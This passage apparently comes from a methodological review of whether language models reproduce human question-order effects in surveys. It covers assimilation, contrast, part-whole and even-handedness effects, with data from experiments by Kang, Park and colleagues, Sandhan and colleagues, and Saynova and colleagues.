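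Kang prints only the answer options, approve and disapprove, for two more question pairs from human polls. Polls of this type are common, and *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) lists 15 that ask about the job Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress are doing. In Kang's first pair, the approval shares fell by 13 and 18 points, but nearly all of the effect came from one assignment of letters to the answers. The two shifts totaled 62 points with that assignment and less than 1 point with the letters swapped. In the second pair, the shifts were 0 and 2 points.

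### Did the second answer move toward the first?

The disagreement probability can help show whether the second answer moved toward the first or away from it, which an order shift does not show. The simplest case is one of Kang's new pairs, about two applicants for the same software engineering job. Candidate K has a two-year employment gap, and Candidate L has changed jobs five times in six years. The questions are whether K should get an interview and whether L should.

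K's share of yes answers was the same in both orders. L's was 56 points lower when the question about L came second, and in that order the model was also 56 points more likely to give the two candidates different answers. The model must therefore have put at least 56% of its probability on yes to both candidates when L came first, and that 56% must have moved to yes for K and no for L when K came first. This is contrast, because the second answer moved away from the first, although Kang labels this pair "consistency". The model may have answered as if only one candidate could get the interview, but no experiment has tested that, and there are no human answers to compare.

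The same arithmetic shows contrast in two more of the four new pairs that Kang labels consistency or contrast, with shifts of about 49 and 73 points. In the fourth pair, both shares rose, by 38 and 99 points.

The Clinton–Gore result also appears to be contrast with both answer keys, meaning that the second answer moved away from the first. Kang gives the direction of the shifts only for the average of the two keys, but the totals for each key match those averages so closely that the direction for each is fairly clear. With one key, Clinton's share of yes answers fell by 56 points when he came second, and Gore's barely changed. With the letters swapped, Gore's rose by 92 points when he came second, and Clinton's barely changed. The disagreement probabilities imply that, with the first key, a yes about Gore often led to a no about Clinton, although the model mostly said yes to both men when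 Clinton came first. With the second key, a no about Clinton nearly always led to a yes about Gore, although the model said no to both when Gore came first. The result would be contrast whichever man Kang's first-listed question is about, whereas people's answers about the two men moved together.

Changing the names to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown reversed the effect. With one answer key, the model almost always said no about Blair when asked about him first, but yes after a yes about Brown. Brown's share of yes answers fell by about 60 points after a no about Blair. Both orders therefore showed strong assimilation, but swapping the answer letters almost removed it. Kang's check for memorised survey results misses the reversal because it compares only the total size of the shifts, which is similar for the original and changed names (74 and 80 points).

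The Gingrich–Dole pair is even less stable. The published totals suggest assimilation with one answer key and contrast with the other, and replacing the names removed the effect. When Kang told the model to answer as an average American in 1995, the total for the original pair dropped from 98 points to 11. The Gingrich–Dole results are best treated as instability, as are those for the racial hostility pair and the first approve–disapprove pair, where the effect appeared with only one key.

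The contrast in the Clinton–Gore and job-applicant pairs may have nothing to do with politicians or candidates. The model may tend to switch answer tokens, following "Yes" with "No" and "A" with "B", which would also move its answers apart. Kang includes no pair of unrelated questions that could rule this out. Armstrong's results for the same Qwen model suggest that contrast may be its usual response under a survey prompt, but not under a helpful-assistant prompt.

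### A political label and the answers after it

Park and colleagues found weak assimilation in GPT-3.5 more or less by accident. One of their surveys first asks for a political orientation, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It then asks how relevant 15 considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, three each on harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. GPT-3.5 nearly always picked the last political option, so its answer was strongly conservative in the original order and strongly liberal when the options were reversed.

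The label did not reflect any political view, so any difference in the later moral answers must come from the text of the conversation.

The table compares the average relevance ratings with those of human liberals and conservatives.

| | "Liberal" runs | "Conservative" runs | Human liberals | Human conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 3.48 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 3.44 |
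| Group loyalty | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 3.03 |
| Authority | 3.36 | 3.34 | 1.88 | 2.81 |
| Purity | 2.88 | 3.07 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

Four of the five ratings differed in the direction that fits the label, and the fifth, authority, hardly changed. But the differences were small, and across the five topics they add up to about 13% of the gap between human liberals and conservatives. When Park and colleagues added up the distances between average ratings, even the "liberal" runs were closer to human conservatives (2.92) than to human liberals (3.34).

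Park and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model fits later answers to an earlier one. They consider it unsurprising in a program trained to continue text plausibly. Their comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the label from that of the reversed list of options, because both were in the text when the model produced its moral ratings. It also cannot measure an order shift, since the political question always came first.

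### Personality tests with a conversation history

In a longer questionnaire, more earlier answers can influence the later ones. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-statement test of five broad personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. The models rated statements such as "You worry about things" on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The test had two versions, one that started a new conversation for every statement and one that kept the model's earlier answers in the conversation.

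The researchers ran each version three times while varying one feature, such as the order of the answer options, and measured the share of statements that got the same score all three times. Keeping the history raised this share in 26 of 35 comparisons. When the order of the options varied, keeping the history raised the share for all seven models, from 45% to 91% for GPT-4-Turbo but only from 37% to 41% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

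This shows that a history can make a model's answers more repeatable, which is different from making each answer more like the one before. A person who alternated between agreeing and disagreeing in the same way every time would get a perfect score for repeatability. Sandhan and colleagues found that as more of GPT-3.5-Turbo's recent answers were kept in the conversation, its answers moved closer to the pattern seen with the full history. They conclude that the earlier answers act as worked examples of how to respond.

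A second experiment tests assimilation more directly. Normally, the models chose the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 statements. When Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with this option, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

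The answers clearly moved toward the earlier ones, but the models may have been repeating the letter C rather than a neutral opinion. The middle option was always C, so the experiment cannot separate these two explanations. A long run of identical answers is also a much stronger cue than the single earlier answer in a split-ballot experiment.

Another comparison suggests that the models were not simply keeping their opinions consistent. Sandhan and colleagues compared answers to 38 pairs of statements with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and to 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models were consistent on the similar pairs but less consistent on the opposite ones. Repeating the same option would produce this pattern, because a stable opinion requires the same answer to both statements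 in a similar pair but different answers to those in an opposite pair.

### Changing the order of the statements

Sandhan and colleagues also arranged the 120 statements in three ways: at random, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. They cite a 2013 study that found people's scores on personality tests hardly depend on such changes. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were also stable. Those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the statements were grouped by trait.

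These are the same two models that copied the planted answers completely, which suggests a possible cause. Agreeing with some statements raises the trait score, while agreeing with others lowers it. A model that keeps choosing the same option through a block of statements about one trait will therefore drift toward a middling score, whatever it would have answered to each statement alone. The study does not test this explanation. It also shows the profiles only as a graph, without a statistical test, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

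The GPT models' profiles changed the most when the researchers added a conversation history, but the order of the statements made little difference. Having earlier answers seems to have mattered more than which statement came just before. A split-ballot experiment would miss this kind of effect, because both halves of the sample have already answered one question when they reach the second.

All seven models are now several generations old, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Sandhan and colleagues separately tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the history had the opposite effect. The share of statements with the same score in all three runs fell from 64% to 14%. They attribute this to inconsistent reasoning, which was sometimes aimed at matching earlier answers and sometimes at guessing what pattern the user expected. In reasoning models, an earlier answer may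 therefore make the next one less predictable without consistently making it more similar or more different.

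## Does a specific question change the answer to a general one?

It is hard to judge a life as a whole without considering its parts, whereas a person can judge Bill Clinton without considering Al Gore. Someone asked about their relationship and then about their life in general has to decide, usually without noticing, whether to include the relationship in the second answer. That decision can change how closely people's two answers are related, as in a 1991 experiment on life satisfaction, and how many people say yes to the general question, as in a 1979 experiment on abortion. Researchers have repeated the 1991 experiment on five language models and, almost certainly, the 1979 experiment on one.

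### Relationships and life satisfaction

*Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991) compared people's satisfaction with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question came first. People who hear the general question first may consider their work, health and money as well as their relationship. If they have just rated the relationship, it is on their minds and counts for more, which can double the correlation without changing the average.

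Another group was told to expect two questions about their life, one on the relationship and one on life as a whole, and then heard the relationship question first. In this group the correlation fell to 0.18.

Schwarz and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out in a 1975 essay, and in particular to the rule against repeating oneself. With the lead-in, people treat the two questions as a single exchange and hear the second as "Apart from your relationship, how is your life?" Without it, they treat the questions as separate items and feel free to use the same information in both answers.

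Two rewordings of the general question support this account. When people were explicitly told to include their relationship, the correlation was 0.61, close to the result without the lead-in. When they were told to leave it out, the correlation was 0.20, close to the result with the lead-in.

The account also predicts that if a survey asks about relationship, work and leisure before it asks about life as a whole, people will take the general question as a request for a summary, with or without a lead-in. Leaving out all three topics would leave them little to talk about. As predicted, the correlations were similar, at 0.46 without the lead-in and 0.48 with it.

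### Comparing two correlations with Cohen's q

Subtracting one correlation from another gives a poor measure of the size of such an effect, because correlations cannot go above 1. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 is a much bigger change in the relation between two answers than a rise from 0 to 0.10. Cohen's q corrects for this by stretching the scale near its ends before subtracting. The stretching is called Fisher's transformation:

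z = atanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Cohen's q is the difference between the two transformed correlations. For the 1991 experiment, atanh(0.67) is 0.81 and atanh(0.32) is 0.33, so q = 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48. The same formula gives 0.10 for the rise from 0 to 0.10, and 0.58 for the rise from 0.85 to 0.95. A positive q here means the answers were more positively correlated when the specific question came first.

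The transformation also makes the margin of error easy to calculate. The standard error of q is √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who got each order. In the 1991 experiment, only about 50 people got each order, so the standard error is 0.21 and the 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.88. The true effect could have been anywhere from barely noticeable to very large.

### The effect did not replicate in people

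When the Many Labs 2 project repeated the experiment with several thousand people, the correlation was 0.44 with the general question first and 0.38 with the relationship question first. The effect was tiny and in the opposite direction from the original (q = −0.07, interval −0.12 to −0.02). FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists only this replication and records it as failed.

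The failure does not necessarily refute the conversational account. Many Labs 2 compared the two question orders but did not vary the lead-in, the part of the 1991 design that tests the account. If some respondents treated the two questions as one exchange and left the relationship out, while others gave it extra weight, the two effects could largely have cancelled out. Alternatively, the order may have hardly affected anyone, and the original correlation of 0.67 may have been partly luck in a small sample. The published correlations are consistent with both explanations.

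The human result to compare a language model with is now a correlation of about 0.4 in both orders, perhaps slightly lower when the specific question comes first. This is the best current estimate of how people behave. A model that reproduced the well-known jump from 0.32 to 0.67 would match the earlier finding but not the larger, more recent sample.

### GPT-3.5 and the wrong sign

Park and colleagues ran their GPT-3.5 version of the experiment twice because the checklist at the end of their first prompt mentioned three questions when there were only two. The corrected version gave a correlation of −0.446 with the general question first and −0.490 with the relationship question first.

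They report q as 0.06, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. That figure is positive because the relation was slightly stronger when the relationship question came first, even though it was negative. Subtracting in the same direction as for people reverses the sign, as in this table:

| Respondents | Correlation, general first | Correlation, specific first | q (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1991 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.88) |
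| People, Many Labs 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.02) |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.07) |

Judged by q alone, GPT-3.5 matches the people in Many Labs 2 almost exactly. The interval rules out an effect as large as the one in 1991, but it is consistent with an effect of −0.07 or no effect. Distinguishing an effect of −0.07 from no effect would take about 3,000 runs in each order, which is a small number of model calls, though it would be a large sample of people.

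That match is misleading. People with better relationships tend to be more satisfied with their lives, but the GPT-3.5 runs that reported a better relationship tended to report lower life satisfaction. In either question order, the model's correlation differs from that of the people in Many Labs 2 by about 0.95 on the q scale, 13 times the order effect in those people.

The wrong sign also matters more in practice than missing an order effect of 0.07, which would change almost nothing. A researcher who used these runs to study whether people with good relationships are more satisfied with their lives would wrongly conclude that they are less satisfied, whichever question came first.

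Park and colleagues point out the negative correlations but do not explain them. Without a persona, any link between the answers had to come from the text. A tendency to pick a different letter for the second answer would produce a negative correlation even without any view about relationships. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a simple test would be to repeat the experiment with the answer letters rearranged for one of the questions.

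### Four later models

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) repeated the same 14 Many Labs 2 studies, including this one, with GPT-4o and three small open-weight models to test whether simulated answers could predict which findings would replicate in people. GPT-4o got both satisfaction questions at once, while the other models got them one at a time, with the earlier answer added to the prompt.

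The researchers produced 1,000 responses for each setup and varied the temperature. The table gives q for the satisfaction experiment.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.95 | −1.08 | −0.51 | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | too little variation | −0.50 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Qwen 2 7B | too little variation | −0.33 | −0.18 | too many invalid answers |
| Mistral 7B | too little variation | −0.85 | too many invalid answers | too many invalid answers |

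Saynova and colleagues do not state which direction a negative q indicates, but their scoring implies it. They count a finding as replicated when a model shows a significant effect in the original direction. Llama at a temperature of 1.0 had a highly significant result on this experiment, yet none of the non-replicable findings counted as replicated for that model. Its effect must therefore have gone against the 1991 result, so a negative q means a lower correlation when the specific question came first.

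All nine usable results go in that direction, and all are statistically significant. The small effect in Many Labs 2 also goes in that direction, so these models come closer to that later human result than to the famous 1991 finding. They were evidently not just reproducing the 1991 finding from their training text. But their effects are much larger than the human one. At a temperature of 1.0, the three usable results are about two and a half to seven times as large.

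The most extreme value, −3.95, would require correlations of about 0.96 in one order and −0.96 in the other. Correlations can reach such values when nearly all the answers are identical, because a few unusual runs can then determine the result. Suppose 995 of 1,000 runs give the same pair of answers and the other five all give one different pair. The correlation is 1 if the second pair is higher on both questions, and −1 if it is higher on one and lower on the other.

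Raising the temperature, which makes answers more varied, shrank the effect in every model that could be compared. GPT-4o's q went from −3.95 to −0.51 with the same questions. The direction of the effect seems stable in these models, but its size depends heavily on a setting the researcher chooses, so it would make little sense to pick a temperature that gives −0.07 and then claim that the model matches people.

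It is also unclear whether these models share GPT-3.5's more basic problem, because Saynova and colleagues publish only the differences between the correlations. A q of −0.23 could mean that the correlation fell from 0.44 to about 0.24, which would be believable in people, or from −0.30 to about −0.49, which would not.

Their main measure is even less informative about question order. It asks only whether a model supports the original finding, so a large effect in the wrong direction counts the same as no effect. GPT-4o gets credit for correctly identifying the 1991 result as non-replicable, although its order effect is about seven times the human one. (Saynova and colleagues list the Many Labs 2 result as non-significant. In fact it was significant in the opposite direction, with p = 0.002 according to Park and colleagues, but the finding counts as non-replicable either way.)

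### Would another setup give better correlations?

The negative correlations come from one model, GPT-3.5, with one prompt, and the setup can matter a great deal. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. The simulations varied the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, how much information the model was given about each person, and whether the questions came all at once, one scale at a time or one by one.

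Cummins compared the results with the real people's answers to two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and one on feelings toward black and white Americans. The versions differed substantially in how well they reproduced the correlation between the two questionnaires. Those that did well on one measure, such as ranking people correctly, often did badly on another.

This was not a question-order experiment, and with only 85 people, the estimated correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2. But it suggests that a better setup might produce a positive correlation between the satisfaction questions. A researcher could start by describing people in happy and unhappy relationships, since the correlation among real people partly reflects such differences. The descriptions would have to avoid giving away the answers. Describing a persona as "happily married and enjoying life" would produce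 the right correlation, but only because the description already answers both questions.

The experiment most relevant to the conversational account would ask a language model the relationship question first, with and without the lead-in. If the model had learned the human habit of not repeating information, the lead-in should lower the correlation. Explicitly telling the model to include or exclude the relationship would provide the same checks as in 1991. No published study appears to have tried this.

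### The abortion experiment

In a 1979 experiment by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, fewer people said yes to a general question about abortion when a specific one came before it. The general question was whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The specific one was whether a woman should be able to get one if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. About 61% said yes to the general question when it came first, but only 48% did when it came second. More than 80% said yes to the specific question, and the order made little difference to that figure.

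The question about not wanting more children is general in that it sets hardly any medical conditions, even though it gives a reason. Someone who hears it first may therefore take it to cover many kinds of pregnancy, including ones with a birth defect. According to the conversational account, people who have just answered a question about birth defects leave those pregnancies out.

The account also explains why only one answer moved, since the birth-defect question is narrow enough to mean the same thing in either position. The rival explanation is that a strong reason makes a weaker one look worse by comparison. If that were right, we would also expect a birth defect to seem a better reason after the weaker one. But support was already so high that it had little room to rise, so the lack of movement is only weak evidence against the rival explanation.

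The abortion effect is a much better test for language models than the satisfaction effect, because Stark and colleagues replicated it in nearly every country they tested. A model that imitates people should therefore show a drop of about 10 points on the general question and little change on the specific one.

### Kang's 1979 pair

Kang's experiment on a small Qwen model includes a pair of yes-or-no questions dated 1979, marked as sensitive and labelled "context contrast". The article does not print their wording, but they are very probably the pair from the abortion experiment, which fits all of these details.

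When Kang asked the questions directly, without a persona, the order made almost no difference. The share of yes answers fell by 0.7 points for one question when it came second, and rose by 0.2 for the other. The two shifts added up to less than 1.5 points even when the answer letters were swapped. But the pair was saturated, so a smaller influence would not have appeared in the shares.

The result was completely different when Kang told the model to answer as an average adult American in 1979. The two order shifts then added up to 100 points, compared with about 13 in people. The model's two answers always agreed in one order and always disagreed in the other, which Kang reports as a QQ imbalance of −1.00, the most extreme value possible. This figure is an average over both answer keys, so it can be −1.00 only if each key gives −1.00. Unlike the Clinton–Gore result, the imbalance therefore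 cannot come from a preference for one letter.

There is a surprisingly human way to get exactly these numbers. In the 1979 survey, most people said yes to both questions when the general one came first. When the birth-defect question came first, most still said yes to it, but support for the general question dropped below half. Now imagine a model that always gives the majority's answer:

| Order | Birth defect | No more children | Do the answers agree? |
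|---|---|---|---|
| General question first | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Specific question first | Yes | No | Never |

The general question would have an order shift of −100 points and the specific one a shift of zero, for a total of 100. The human effect of 13 points would become a complete reversal because it happened to cross 50%. Giving the majority's answer would be a reasonable way to follow the instruction, since it asks for an average American.

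But other patterns fit the published numbers equally well. The answer about the birth defect could have flipped, or the answer to the general question could have moved the other way. The sign of the imbalance shows that the answers agreed when Kang's first-listed question came first, so the human-like pattern is possible only if Kang lists the general question first. The article does not report the shift in each answer for this condition, but Kang has archived the records of every run, so it should be possible to check which answer moved and in which direction.

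Even if the pattern turns out to be human-like, memorisation could explain it. The abortion experiment is famous, and the instruction included the year it took place. Kang's check for memorised results did not cover this pair of questions. A fairer test would use a new pair with the same structure, such as whether an employee should be able to work from home for any reason and whether one should be able to do so while recovering from surgery. A new sample of people would also have to answer these questions, because there is no human result for comparison.

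## Do models treat two rival sides evenly once both are asked about?

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters from other countries and let them send news home. When this question came first, 37% said yes. Another group was first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% of that group then said yes to admitting Communist reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the experiment in 1950. The shift of 36 points is about three times the size of the abortion effect.

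In 1983, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig attributed such results to the norm of even-handedness. People asked only about Communist reporters can judge them alone, and in 1948 most Americans disliked Communist countries. But people who have just said that Russia should let American reporters in find it harder to refuse Communist reporters the same right. The effect was considerably smaller when Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, according to Stark and colleagues.

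In *Question Order and Fair Play*, Lorenz and colleagues (1995) define the effect as people favouring one side in a pair of equally specific questions that are complementary or competing. This distinguishes it from the part-whole effects of the abortion and life-satisfaction questions.

### Why the two answers move in opposite directions

Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 would admit both American and Communist reporters, 50 would admit only the Americans and 10 would admit neither. If question order had no effect, 90 would say yes to the Americans and 40 to the Communists, whichever question came first.

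Now suppose that half of the 50 people with mixed views feel bound to repeat their first answer. When the American question comes first, those 25 people say yes to both, so support for Communist reporters rises from 40 to 65. When the Communist question comes first, the same 25 say no to both, so support for American reporters falls from 90 to 65. Coming second therefore raises support for the less popular side and lowers it for the more popular one. In both orders, the number of people who give two different answers drops from 50 to 25.

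The shares alone are not enough to establish that fairness is the reason. Clinton's share also rose and Gore's also fell when they were asked about second, and the usual explanation is that people saw the two men as similar. The main reason to infer a fairness norm is that the questions are about opponents who want the same right, such as unions and businesses or Americans and Communists.

### Unions and businesses

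The experiment on campaign contributions provides the best evidence on the norm because researchers have repeated it in several countries. Respondents say whether labour unions and businesses should be free to give money to political campaigns. The table shows the percentage who said yes in the original 1947 American poll and in seven of the samples that Stark and colleagues collected between 2013 and 2015.

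| Sample | Unions first | Unions second | Businesses first | Businesses second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947 | 23.2 | 16.3 | 13.3 | 23.6 |
| United States | 43.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 43.1 |
| Canada | 24.1 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 23.4 |
| Netherlands | 13.6 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| United Kingdom | 27.8 | 25.8 | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Denmark | 33.0 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
| Taiwan | 9.8 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
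| Iceland | 4.3 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 12.9 |

In 1947, unions and businesses got almost the same support within each half of the sample, but the order of the questions affected how much support both got. When unions came first, 23.2% said yes to unions and 23.6% to businesses. When businesses came first, 16.3% said yes to unions and 13.3% to businesses.

The later samples are less symmetrical. In the first six, from the United States to Taiwan, the less popular group gained significantly when asked about second. The more popular group lost significantly only in the United States and Canada. People seem more willing to extend a permission than a refusal, though a shift of 1 or 2 points would be hard to detect in samples of this size.

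Denmark and Taiwan are a good check on the explanation, because people there preferred businesses to unions. Unions gained in both, as the fairness norm predicts. Icelanders also preferred businesses, but there businesses gained 4.3 points when the question about them came after the one about unions, a significant shift that fairness can't explain.

According to Stark and colleagues, the effect occurs only if people accept the norm, view the two sides differently, and don't think of the norm until the second question. The last condition suggests that better-educated people should show a weaker effect, because they may think of the other side straight away. Some earlier studies found this, but Stark and colleagues did not.

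People apparently follow the norm even without an interviewer to whom they want to seem fair. Nearly all the early evidence on how question form and order affect answers came from face-to-face or telephone interviews, as Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987) point out in *A Comparison of Response Effects in Self-Administered and Telephone Surveys*. But the recent American and Canadian respondents answered online, and both groups showed the full pattern. The text of the two questions seems to be enough to produce the effect, so it is reasonable to look for it in a language model.

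### A refusal that carries over and a permission that does not

Kang's experiment on a small Qwen model includes three older question pairs labelled "reciprocity" and a new pair labelled "mutual obligation". The article does not include the wording of any of the four. Here, X means the side Kang lists first and Y means the other, to avoid confusion with the answer letters A and B.

| Pair | Answers when X came first | Answers when Y came first | Total shift with each answer key, in points |
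|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War | No to both: at least 73% | Yes to Y, then no to X: at least 73% | 96 and 50 |
| Undated | Yes to both: 39%; no to both: 61% | No to both: 100% | 136 and 19 |
| 2008 campaign | X too critical, Y not: at least 34% | Y too critical, X not: at least 39% | 146 and 3 |
| Mutual obligation | Yes to both: at least 89% | Yes to Y, then no to X: at least 92% | Letters not tested |

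Kang publishes the full table of paired answers only for the undated pair. The "at least" figures are the smallest probabilities that fit the published shifts and disagreement probabilities.

The Cold War pair is very probably the reporter experiment. Both questions take yes-or-no answers, and before the first one the model gets a note that the survey dates from the Cold War era and that the model should give its own assessment of that period. X's share of yes answers differed by only 0.1 points between the two positions, while Y's fell by 73 points when Y came second.

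These shifts suggest that refusing one side led the model to refuse the other, but allowing one side did not lead it to allow the other. The paired answers support this. The disagreement probability was 73 points higher when Y came first, so at least 73% of the model's probability in that order must have been on yes to Y followed by no to X. With X first, at least the same amount was on no to both. The model refused X in either position but allowed Y only when Y came first.

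If X stands for the Communist reporters, the model shows only half of the human pattern and lacks the better-known half. In 1948, support for Communist reporters rose by 36 points after the question about American ones, but in the model it did not rise at all. The later experiments on unions and businesses also found that permissions carried over to the second question more reliably than refusals.

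A simpler explanation for the same figures is that the model nearly always answered no to the second question. That would produce no–no when X came first and yes–no when Y came first, even if the answers about the two sides were unrelated. Checking how the model answers about Y after it says yes to X would test this. A yes would show that the first answer matters, while a no would point to a habit of refusing in the second turn. Kang's method covers this case, but the model so rarely said yes to X that these answers barely affect the published totals. The archived records should contain them.

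Swapping the answer letters changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Y fell about 96 points with one letter assignment and 50 with the other. This is one of the steadier results among Kang's older pairs with large shifts, even though the difference between the two assignments is larger than the human effect.

### Treated alike, but according to order

The undated pair comes closest to even-handedness. Here is the full set of paired answers:

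| Order | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.613 |
| Y first | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The model said yes to X, the favoured side, with a probability of 38.7% when X came first and zero when it came second, an order shift of −38.7 points. The probability of a yes to Y rose from zero when Y came first to 38.7% when it came second, a shift of +38.7 points.

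This is an extreme version of the American result from 1947. The model treated the two sides identically in each conversation, but which treatment they got depended on the order. The result also avoids the problem with the Cold War pair. The model had a substantial probability of either permitting or refusing X, and its answer about Y matched in both cases, so a general habit of saying no in the second turn cannot explain the result.

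The match is nevertheless too perfect for a human sample and would make a pollster suspicious. The rate at which the model treated the two sides differently was zero to three decimal places, whereas about 22% of people gave different answers about Clinton and Gore. Some people have a firm reason to favour one side, or don't feel bound by their first answer.

The effect also depends heavily on which letter stands for yes and which for no. When X came first, the model answered yes to both sides 68% of the time with one answer key and 9% with the other, so the average of 38.7% doesn't describe its behaviour with either key. Swapping the letters changed its usual answer from yes to no. The model still treated the two sides equally after the swap, but it answered yes to X less often, and the size of the order effect depends on how often it does so.

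### Two pairs that do not fit

The 2008 pair is very probably about whether John McCain and Barack Obama, that year's presidential candidates, had been too personally critical of each other. Pew Research Center's *Obama's Lead Widens* reports that 56% of 2,599 registered voters polled that October thought McCain had been too critical, and 26% thought Obama had. The poll's answer options match Kang's.

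Even-handed people who had just criticised one candidate would also criticise the other. With one assignment of letters to answers, the model did the opposite. It mostly judged whichever of X and Y came first too critical, but not the one that came second. The shares of "too critical" answers for X and Y fell by a combined 146 points when each came second instead of first. When the answer letters were swapped, the total shift was less than 3 points.

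Swapping the answer letters removed the effect. A fixed habit of answering A and then B cannot explain this by itself, because the swap would then have reversed the effect. But an effect that appears with only one assignment of letters to answers is not good evidence about whether the model follows a norm of fairness.

Of the three older pairs, Kang repeated only this one with a persona, an average adult American in 2008. The persona ended the saturation, which it did for no other pair, and the answers became more varied. But the total shift due to question order rose from 74 to 89 points.

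The Pew poll also shows why one average American is a poor substitute for an electorate. Among voters certain to support Obama, 81% thought McCain too critical and 12% thought Obama too critical. Among those certain to support McCain, the figures were 24% and 41%. The norm would push these two camps in opposite directions. An Obama supporter who has just said Obama is not too critical may feel bound to go easier on McCain, while a McCain supporter who has just said Obama is too critical may feel bound to be harder on McCain. The shift in the whole sample depends on the balance between the two camps, which a single persona cannot represent.

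The mutual-obligation pair is new, so the model cannot have learned a published result for it. When X came first, the model nearly always answered yes to both questions. When Y came first, it nearly always answered yes to Y and then no to X. Asking Y first therefore lowered the share of yes answers to X by more than 90 percentage points, but changed the share for Y by only a few.

The model would have answered yes to both questions in either order if it had copied its previous answer or treated the two sides alike. Instead, it behaved as if an obligation on Y excused X but an obligation on X did not excuse Y. The wording of the questions might justify this difference, or the difference might equally be an accident of phrasing. We can't tell which from the published results, because Kang did not test these questions with answer letters or reworded versions. People have not answered this pair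 either.

By Kang's definition, it is also the only unsaturated pair of the 18 without a persona. Its answers varied less than that label suggests, and it would count as saturated if the threshold were 97.5% instead of 99%.

### Fairness, copying or a decisive model?

A model could have picked up the norm from human writing, which contains many arguments that one side deserves what the other gets. Later training to be balanced could have strengthened it. The undated pair fits this explanation, but the other three do not fully fit it. Kang's pair about two job applicants does not fully fit it either, because the model often said yes to one and then no to the other.

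The model may just be copying its previous letter, which would explain the undated pair as well as fairness does. Swapping the letters cannot rule this out, because Kang keeps each letter's meaning the same throughout a conversation. If A means yes in both questions, a model that repeats its judgment also repeats its letter.

But copying can't be a general rule for this model, because it fails for the job applicants, the mutual-obligation pair and the Cold War pair when Y comes first. Armstrong's results for the same model under a survey prompt also suggest that there is no such rule. The model seems to repeat its answer on some questions and switch on others.

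Saturation can make any of these tendencies look much stronger than it is. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), which concerns moral dilemmas, summarises the effect of a question's framing in one equation:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P is the probability of an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's underlying leaning is θ, the push from the framing is m, and a smaller s makes the model's answers more decisive. The paper applies the equation to the wording and order of answers, but an earlier question could act as a push in the same way.

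With a leaning of 1, a push of 2 and s = 5, the probability is 65% when the push is upward and 45% when it is downward, a difference of 20 points. With s = 0.5, the same leaning and push give 99.8% and 12%, a difference of 88 points. A larger shift in a model therefore need not mean that the earlier question influenced the model more than it influences people, because the model may just turn small differences into more extreme probabilities.

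However, saturation doesn't explain the direction of a shift. Something besides decisiveness must move the answer about Y toward yes after a yes about X.

### Conditions that would separate the explanations

Rewording the second question would help distinguish a model that treats both sides evenly from one that repeats its previous answer. After "Should unions be free to contribute?", the researcher could ask, "Should the law ban businesses from contributing?" A model that has just said unions should be free to contribute would answer "no" if it were being fair, but "yes" if it were copying its previous answer. The researcher would also need to ask the original version for comparison, since some models are more likely to answer "no" when a question is about a ban.

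If the answers are lettered, the researcher could make an even smaller change by using "A = Yes" for the first question and "A = No" for the second. A model that treats both sides equally would then have to switch letters, while a model that copies its first answer would repeat the same letter.

A third condition would replace the question about the rival with an unrelated one, such as whether a town should build a swimming pool. If saying yes about unions makes the model more willing to let businesses contribute but doesn't change its answer about the pool, the relationship between unions and businesses matters. If its answer about the pool changes just as much, the model is responding to the previous yes. No published study appears to have combined these conditions with a classic even-handedness pair.

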